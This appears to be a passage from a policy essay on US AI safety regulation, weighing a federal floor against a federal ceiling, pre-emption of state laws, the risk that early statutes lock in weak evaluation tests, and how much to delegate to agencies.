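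Under OpenAI's "reverse federalism" plan, as the Institute for Security and Technology describes it, Congress would write the laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal law and then pre-empt the states. This would keep current requirements but make them a ceiling that states could not exceed. The Center for American Progress (2025) wants a strong federal floor that lets states go further, and Amodei mostly agrees in his November essay. The choice between a floor and a ceiling matters most where the federal text is weaker than the strictest state law. A framework that a company publishes for California is already available to readers in Texas, so a weak federal floor would add little to what Americans have now, while a weak ceiling would reduce it.

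Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) expects pressure for much heavier regulation, but thinks the threat of a presidential veto could produce a light-touch law. The new majority can also refuse to pass the pre-emption of state laws that the president wants. The obvious bargain would give the president a national standard in return for duties stricter than California's. The other likely result is no federal law. By early December, Congress had passed neither pre-emption nor a federal safety standard, so the state laws still stood.

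### Whether early law locks in weak tests

Some people who want strict rules are wary of writing them too soon, because lawmakers would have to choose tests and thresholds while evaluators still disagree about what the tests measure. Once a law names a test, companies build their compliance departments around it and then have a reason to oppose a better one. Newsom made a version of this argument when he vetoed SB 1047, saying that a law aimed only at the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". The AEI report on the state laws concludes that legislators should begin by requiring transparency, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

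The American record partly supports the worry about lock-in. Choices California legislators made in 2025 shaped both the RAISE Act and Anthropic's draft federal bill. But Illinois legislators kept the audits that California had removed, so the first law need not determine what later ones require. A federal ceiling would prevent states from making such corrections, so lock-in is a much bigger danger under one.

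Supporters of early law, like supporters of AI treaties, reply that a law can fix the duty and let an agency update the details. Existing laws allow this to very different degrees. The EU can change its computation threshold or designate a model below it, and New York's new office can write rules. California's technology department can only make recommendations, the first due by 1 January 2027, according to the California Legislature analysis. The federal draft of June 2026 also relied on yearly recommendations for its main definitions, starting in 2028, so its threshold could have stayed the same for most of the three years in which states could not have acted.

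Delegation works only if the agency has enough staff and is willing to use its power. An agency that can raise a threshold to spare harmless models can also raise it to please an industry, and it can do so with less publicity than a legislature. The best protection is probably for the statute to set some requirements that the agency cannot change. For example, it could require outside evaluation of every covered model and let the agency decide only which tests the evaluators run and which models are covered. The tests would still go out of date, but developers could not use that as a reason to skip outside evaluation.
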